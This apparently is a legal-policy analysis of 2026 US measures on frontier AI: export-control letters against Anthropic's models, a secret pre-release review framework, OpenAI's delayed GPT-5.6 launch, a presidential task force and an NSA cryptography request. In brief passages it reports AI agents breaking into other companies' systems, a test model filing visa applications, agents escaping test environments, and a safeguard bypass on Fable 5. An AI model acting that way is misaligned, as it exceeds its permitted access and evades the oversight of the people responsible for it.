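A company might still object that weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because both are numbers that a computer runs and people can't read. The rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code but not object code. If a court accepted the comparison, Anthropic would not need a license to let its foreign staff in the United States work with the weights, although sending the weights abroad would remain an export.

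But a control on weights would not have affected Fable 5's customers, because the weights stay on computers run by Anthropic and its partners. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept away some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

The government already had a rule on weights, though it had since disavowed it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. According to JD Supra, a publisher of legal alerts, the rule required a license to send the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations anywhere in the world. It classed weights as technology, which would have helped the government against the object-code argument. It also had exceptions meant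 to reduce the disruption for allies and American firms' foreign partners.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which officials called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both describe the rule as rescinded. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from Congress's audit office dated a month before Lutnick's letter, found that the department had only told its staff not to enforce it. The rule remains legally in effect until BIS completes a new rulemaking. The law firm Pillsbury warns that companies therefore still face some legal exposure, since the government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 act.

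When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations included a published control on model weights, with a numerical threshold and exceptions for friendly countries. His letter had no threshold or exceptions. Relying on the published control would have been awkward after the administration's earlier statements about it, and it would not have stopped ordinary customers from using Fable 5.

### A model's outputs

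Rozenshtein suggests another theory, based on the answers a model gives. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a user abroad working instructions for such software, the answer might count as controlled technology. This theory avoids the question of whether anything was released, because the user receives the answer.

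This seems the most convincing way to apply the existing rules to a model in daily use, and it fits what officials said they feared. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and most people use Fable 5 for other things. For example, if a lawyer in Madrid asks it to summarize a lease, no export rule covers the answer.

To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers while allowing other uses. The factual dispute about the bypass therefore matters legally. A temporary blanket ban might be a reasonable precaution if the safeguards were as weak as Sacks suggested, but it was far too broad if they were as strong as Anthropic claimed.

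The letter did not make this argument. The Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick named the models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build. Answers the model has not yet written are at most technology that a user has potential access to, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

### Remote use

The letter had its greatest effect on people who simply used the models over the internet, and there its legal basis is weakest.

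BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. A customer who rents time on a computer in Virginia sends instructions and gets results back, but the computer is not exported. Using Fable 5 is much the same. The user sends a question to a server and gets an answer back, without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

#### The distillation argument

The government's strongest reply is that selling a foreign customer access to a model may eventually hand over much of what makes it valuable, so the law should treat access as a release. Through distillation, a customer can copy a model's abilities without its weights by sending it an enormous number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have done this to Claude.

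The Harvard Law Review answers that a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 a release.

The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for those abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. A company that ships a controlled program to another country has exported it, whatever form the code takes. For a customer in Paris, the better and simpler argument is that Anthropic shipped only answers.

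Distillation also seems a poor reason for a ban this wide. It takes a huge number of queries, which a developer can look for and limit. The danger comes from organizations able to train a rival model, and a rule could target them without covering every foreign student with a subscription.

Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations do not apply to software that is already widely available to the public, since it said it had deployed its model to hundreds of millions of people. The government would answer that the public could use Fable 5 but could not get the model itself. That is true, but saying so would weaken the government's case because it comes close to admitting that use is not a transfer. If access does amount to a release, then Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to much of the world on June 9.

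#### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the 2018 act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips that they could not legally buy. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a control on remote access would require a determination that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

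The bill suggests that existing law does not cover remote use. When the House voted, Crowell & Moring (2026) noted that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, described the bill as closing a "dangerous loophole", which would not exist if the 2018 act already reached someone using an American system from abroad.

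This evidence helps Anthropic's side but is not decisive. The House's opinion in 2026 does not determine the meaning of what Congress enacted in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's past practice probably counts for more. An agency can reinterpret its rules, but courts usually expect it to say so and explain why, and Lutnick did neither in his letter. The Senate version was still a bill in late June, so he could not rely on it. If it passes, a future secretary will have a much stronger legal basis for a similar order, but would first have to make the finding about serious risk.

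### Emergency sanctions law as an alternative

IEEPA, the emergency powers law in the tariff case, is also the legal basis for most US sanctions, and in some ways it fits better than export-control law. It isn't limited to exports, so the government would not need to prove that anyone exported anything. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs the sanctions, already bars companies from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. The president had also declared a relevant emergency in Executive Order 13873, which addresses threats from foreign adversaries to American information technology.

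The Harvard Law Review considers this route even weaker legally than the one Lutnick took. The emergency order deals mainly with risky technology coming into the United States, and officials must determine which countries or persons are adversaries. Naming Canada as one would be hard to justify. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

IEEPA also has an explicit exception, the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the act to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Congress wanted Americans to be able to exchange ideas even with countries under sanctions. Fable 5's answers are mostly text, so a company could argue that they qualify. The government could respond that a service that writes new text on request is different from existing materials, and that working instructions for an attack are closer to a tool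 than to a book. No court has decided whether the exception covers an AI model's answers.

The government would have trouble using IEEPA to cut off all non-Americans. It could use the act more safely against named targets, such as a Chinese developer it suspects of distillation.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated with the government after June 12. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the talks as intense and daily.

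On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The export controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. For a few days, a cabinet secretary decided by name which organizations could use a commercial product, and he had not published any criteria.

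Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes him explaining that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more of ordinary customers' harmless programming work. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

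The company also made broader promises to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to assign engineers to help officials test them. It would share its reports on threats before publishing them and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in his June 26 letter.

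Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of this was compelled access. Anthropic might have made most of these promises anyway, since it had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and had publicly supported a government power to block unsafe models. But it announced them on the day the controls ended, after 18 days without its best product.

After the formal controls ended, Anthropic was still not entirely free to choose who used Mythos 5. The company said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

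### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A customer's lawsuit might have tested the letter in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Several of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, Legion sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled, and it planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

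Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also raised the exception for informational materials. Arguing that officials had exceeded their powers was sensible because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge a federal agency, so a judge could not simply have asked whether Lutnick's reasoning was sound.

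Anthropic stayed out of the case and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It had good reason to be polite, because it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designations and Lutnick could restore its models faster than any court could.

Legion dropped the suit in July, after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question or on whether remote use of a model is an export.

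The department has not given up the power it claimed. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward with a new model. Kessler said developers are now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they skip the voluntary review in the June 2 executive order.

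## The voluntary review of new models before release

The review Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order lets developers show their most capable models to the government before giving them to anyone else. OpenAI nevertheless held back its next model that month because officials asked it to. Critics on the left and the right called the arrangement a licensing system.

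### What the order provides

Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking prompted the order. Trump planned to sign a version on May 21 but canceled the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he said the United States was leading everybody and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Officials then cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him to sign, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

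The review is in Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to "covered frontier models", which qualify only on the basis of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that excelled at designing dangerous biological viruses but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The benchmarks are classified, and officials share results with developers "as appropriate". Under Trump's order, a developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas President Biden's 2023 order had a published threshold that any developer could check for itself.

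Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build the benchmarks, and did not name one agency to handle testing. He gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although it already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the order.

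The government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so public release could come well over a month after the government gets access.

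The order also leaves open what the government may do with a model during the review. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use, which the agencies were to work out with developers. A rule on use would be important because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it does not forbid officials from imposing such a requirement under other legal authority. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the export powers that Lutnick used ten days later. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not sue officials for ignoring the disclaimer.

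The order has no end date, no appeal process for a developer that disagrees with a finding, and no provision for what happens if the government dislikes a model. Those omissions make sense if the program is truly voluntary, since a developer that can release its model anyway has little need to appeal.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The agencies had until August 1 to design the review, so it had no rules yet when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

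On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, news came out that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had formally asked OpenAI to begin the release with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios's source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

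OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) described the first customers as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean that OpenAI chose its partners and simply told officials who they were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a stricter process, in which the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Officials published no criteria for that feedback.

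OpenAI complied with some reluctance. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Altman posted that the limited preview was "bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch.

The government had reasonable grounds to examine GPT-5.6 more closely. OpenAI placed it below the highest cyber risk level in its own safety policy because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

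On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved GPT 5.6. *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that, by then, CAISI had run more tests and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official denied that there had been any approval and, citing the June 2 order, said, "No such permission is required or granted."

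GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. That day Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what standard the model had to meet or whether the changes made it safer.

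The official's denial and Altman's account can both be literally true. The order did not require OpenAI to wait, and the White House says nobody issued a permit. But OpenAI changed its launch plan and made further changes while negotiating with two cabinet secretaries. It did not release the model widely until they were satisfied.

### The choice of early customers

On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who gets new models early. CNBC had two sources, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. Under a new government program, "Gold Eagle", companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into a launch, according to Quartz (2026).

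A White House official again replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies decide their "timing and scope." Scope presumably includes who gets a model, so this conflicts with CNBC's account. CNBC's account is plausible, since Lutnick had just listed the roughly 100 organizations that could use Mythos 5 and officials had just commented on OpenAI's customers by name.

If the report is right, the program goes further than the order. Quartz describes Gold Eagle as an AI clearinghouse. Trump did create one, but he assigned it to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A separate provision lets developers "collaborate" with the government to select early partners, but it does not give officials a veto.

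Officials have a sensible reason to be involved in the choice. The order is partly meant to get strong models to defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Developers choosing for themselves have often favored large corporate customers, even though a hacker who gets into a small utility can cut off a town's water.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the review framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms among them. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington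 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

The public knows about the framework's contents from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

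The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that volunteers a model may be unable to use it for most purposes for a month, a considerable loss when developers use their newest models to build the next ones. The limit would also address a real danger, because an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

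The order does not distinguish between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones, so it is not the source of the exclusion of open models. The exclusion spares open-model developers a review, but some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

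The White House has not cited security reasons for keeping the framework secret. Its contents are unclassified, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they are relying largely on memory. Five weeks later, participants still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. One source summarized the definition of a frontier model by saying that companies are supposed to know when they are making one.

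Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Semafor reports a concern that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. By September, a coalition from the left and right was asking for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still private on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Adam Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still private on October 13, two weeks after the White House had presented a separate accord with AI companies. The White House has apparently not published it since.

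### Conner's argument that this is licensing

Conner, who directs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now determines what standards a new model must meet, who may have early access and when the public may use it. In his view, no single step creates a licensing regime, but together the steps have the same effect as one. Critics use "de facto licensing" to mean a system in which developers wait for government approval that no statute requires.

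Conner's argument depends on the June 12 letter. Without it, a developer could ignore the review without obvious consequences. He regards the letter as an implicit threat to every later model, and he thinks OpenAI agreed to the limited preview with Anthropic's experience in mind.

Conner is most worried about favoritism that nobody could detect, and gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own. Because the partner list and the criteria are secret, an excluded company would have no way to prove that it had been treated unfairly.

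People who usually want much less regulation than Conner have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that events had confirmed its author's early view that the order was an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the Trump team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

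The comparison with licensing is imperfect because a developer that skips this review breaks no law unless an agency acts against it separately, while selling a product without a required license is normally illegal from the start. The review also excludes open models. Conner grants that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

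### The case for the arrangement

The administration finished the framework two months after the order was signed, and GPT-5.6 reached the public less than two weeks after its preview. Congress had passed no comparable law. A threshold in a statute could also be out of date within a year, while the NSA's director can revise a classified threshold as soon as models improve.

Some of what officials know about threats has to stay secret. For example, they may know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to get a particular model, or that a flaw in widely used software has no patch yet. Publishing the tests could also make them less useful. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers might "game" the benchmarks.

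These are good reasons to classify the tests and the intelligence behind them, but not to withhold the procedure. A hacker would learn almost nothing from a document stating which office receives a model, how long the review lasts and how a developer can object. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that government access to models is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, but objects that outsiders can't see the criteria for this review.

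Developers had also agreed to a good deal of government testing before the order. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the framework was finished. After the GPT-5.6 talks, Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly.

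That consent has some value, but it comes from the companies best placed to benefit. RUSI notes that early government access can give a developer an advantage in winning contracts, and that trusted partner status may itself be valuable. Small developers outside the August meeting did not consent, and neither did the customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

Anthropic released Fable 5 almost two months before officials finished the review framework, so Lutnick's letter to the company was not a penalty for skipping the review. But according to the government's account, Lutnick acted because Anthropic had turned down an informal request to fix or withdraw the model. Any developer could conclude that refusing such a request might bring an order within hours, even though the White House called the review voluntary.

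OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, while Fable 5 was still offline. If it had refused, it would have been releasing a model that officials compared to Mythos, over the objections of two White House offices and about a day after the author of the Anthropic letter had told Altman he wanted the whole government's approval. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, but these circumstances made a threat unnecessary.

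OpenAI's decision to show GPT-5.6 to the government looks voluntary, since the company had begun doing so before the letter and its competitors had signed testing agreements in May. The delay seems closer to compelled than to voluntary. OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave it up only when asked, after the letter had made refusal much riskier. It might have agreed even without the Anthropic episode, to stay on good terms with a government that is also a large customer. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

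Kessler's July remark about the "tools at our disposal" strengthens that reading, because he could have said instead that the order leaves the choice to the developer.

### Why mandatory licensing would need Congress

As Mark and Scher concluded in 2025, the major questions doctrine means that only Congress could authorize a system requiring developers to obtain a license or certificate before building or releasing a model. They favor restricting the release of dangerous models, so their objection is to imposing such a system without Congress's authorization.

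Executive Order 14409 would lack that authorization if it made the review mandatory. Trump issued it under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without citing a particular statute. A judge who gave the doctrine little weight could still find that no law authorizes the requirement. The government would most likely cite the export-control statute, but that statute covers transfers to foreign countries and foreign persons, so it would be a strange basis for regulating when an American company may sell a model to an American customer.

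The administration avoids the problem by insisting that there is no requirement. This denial is legally useful as well as politically convenient, because a court has to find that the government requires something before it can ask whether Congress allowed it. OpenAI agreed to the delay, so it had no order to challenge. A customer left off the preview list would have had to show that the government, and not OpenAI, had excluded it, probably without seeing their correspondence. The clearest way to get a ruling would be for a developer to refuse, release its model and wait for a formal order, but its product might already be offline by then.

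## Requests from officials without a statute behind them

An official needs no legal authority to ask a company for something. Because the company may refuse, the request is not an order that a court could review, and the official has no duty to say what standard applies or when the request ends. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after such a request. By the end of the year, a White House task force was asking developers to report their accidents, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly asked three developers to stop a line of mathematical research.

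### The accord of September 29

President Trump's one-page accord with AI companies sets no penalties and no timeline, and Trump has called it "morally binding". Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the event but declined to sign. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles reported.

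No court would enforce a one-page pledge without terms, but the pledge could still matter legally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Officials seem to be counting on something like this. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports their view that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law that rival ordinary government oversight. That view is optimistic, because securities law protects investors, and an accident may harm the public without any shareholder having been misled.

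Signing looks voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon refused to sign with the president's staff watching, and there is no public sign that either company suffered for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump named four officials on October 4 to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memorandum calling the company a supply chain risk. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

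Stan describes a body that has no statutory authority and no budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Senate does not confirm a chief of staff, and presidents of both parties have resisted letting theirs testify to Congress. The Force's papers may also be hard to get. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that a task force of senior officials under President Reagan was not an "agency" subject to the Freedom of Information Act, because it advised the president and had no substantial power of its own.

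The Force can't order a developer to do anything, but its members have considerable power in their regular jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Ferguson can demand documents, and Michael has a say in which models the Pentagon buys. A developer that gets a request from the Force therefore has to consider those powers, even if no one mentions them.

On October 15 the Force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan, the members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

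Kupor defended this approach, telling Curi that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulations on it that have unintended effects. His objection is reasonable for technical thresholds, which go out of date quickly, but it does not apply to a statute that sets a procedure and leaves the thresholds to an agency. Kupor also suggested that the Force might eventually divide AI regulation among existing agencies.

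By early December, the Force had apparently published no findings, rules or reporting procedure. It still had two months left, so this is weak evidence about whether it will succeed.

### Incident reports and the threat of export controls

The Force was formed after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. In the week of the charter, its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Michael took on the job of building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

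The government has good reason to want these reports. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and early warning of such an event would let other firms protect themselves. A developer has a motive to keep quiet, or at least to wait until it understands what happened.

No federal statute requires a developer to report such incidents to the Force, but Michael explained in an interview what "not tolerated" means. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. Developers knew what he meant because an export-control letter had taken Anthropic's best models offline in June.

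Michael's candor has some value, because a company is better off knowing what the government might do than learning it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. A developer that hides incidents may also be more dangerous than one that reports them, and officials can't judge a risk they haven't heard about. But Congress allowed export controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, not as a penalty for poor cooperation, and Michael's standard could cover anything from hiding a break-in to arguing too long over a contract. He also works at the Pentagon, while the Commerce Department runs export controls.

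Ferguson's position is awkward for a different reason. He was in the room when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, and the FTC is investigating both companies, along with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped from their test environments. An FTC investigation has a basis in statute. The recipient of a civil investigative demand can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow it, and the commission has to go to a judge to enforce it. A request from the Force has no such basis or protections. The Force has published no rule that would keep a voluntary incident report from reaching Ferguson's investigators, so a careful lawyer might tell a developer to report as little as possible.

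The government could have formally required reports under the Defense Production Act, as President Biden did for safety tests. Such an order would have had to specify which incidents count and who must report them.

### The NSA's request to stop cryptography research

Encryption protects messages and bank accounts with mathematical problems that no known computer can solve in a useful amount of time. In 2026, work by unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that some of these problems are easier than experts had believed. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in private talks that began in the summer, the two companies, and Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center about their progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

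*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to halt cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Reuters then reported that both companies and Google had paused. The reported dates differ. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates Anthropic's pause to October and the other two to November, while *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) dates OpenAI's to October. VandeHei was not sure that all of them had complied.

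On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). So the public does not have the text of the request, its date, or an official's admission that it exists.

#### What the companies announced

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" and had reported them promptly. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement does not mention a request or a pause.

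The companies came close to describing a pause when they said they were adding safeguards so that neither the models they sell nor the ones they use themselves would help anyone find new ways to break common encryption. A researcher whose own company's model refuses to work on code-breaking has more or less had to stop. But the companies also defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as pushing back against restrictions on US labs.

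The companies may well have wanted to stop anyway. Faisal cites a report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to keep the company's AI away from mathematics that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But one source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated.

#### The case for the request and against it

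Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and use it. The fear is reasonable for a company that guards its own secrets. The harm would be very hard to undo, because spies who have stored years of encrypted traffic could read it as soon as they had a working method. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the people and skills to handle an encryption crisis. The NSA's request was also useful because it helped lead the government to publicly urge organizations on December 2 to change to the new standards, sooner than the companies had expected.

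Critics doubt that a pause at three American companies can keep the mathematics secret. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. He also pointed out that the NSA works on both attack and defense, and said that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If the agency hears about a weakness first, it could exploit it before anyone fixes it, and no published term of the request prevents this.

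Secrecy also did harm. Johnson writes that people online made increasingly dire guesses because neither the government nor the companies identified the affected standards. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value. The Financial Times had reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common standard for websites and online banking, but no official had confirmed it.

The NSA is considering more permanent rules. According to Reuters' sources, these would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work with AI, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial models can do for users who look for weaknesses in encryption. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency has already shown these proposals to companies. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous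 Threat to Speech* (2026) adds that academics would lose access to AI tools for this work, and calls the agency's legal authority unclear. Companies with international researchers would have trouble getting clearances, because the government generally gives them only to US citizens. Some researchers might have to stop working on their own results.

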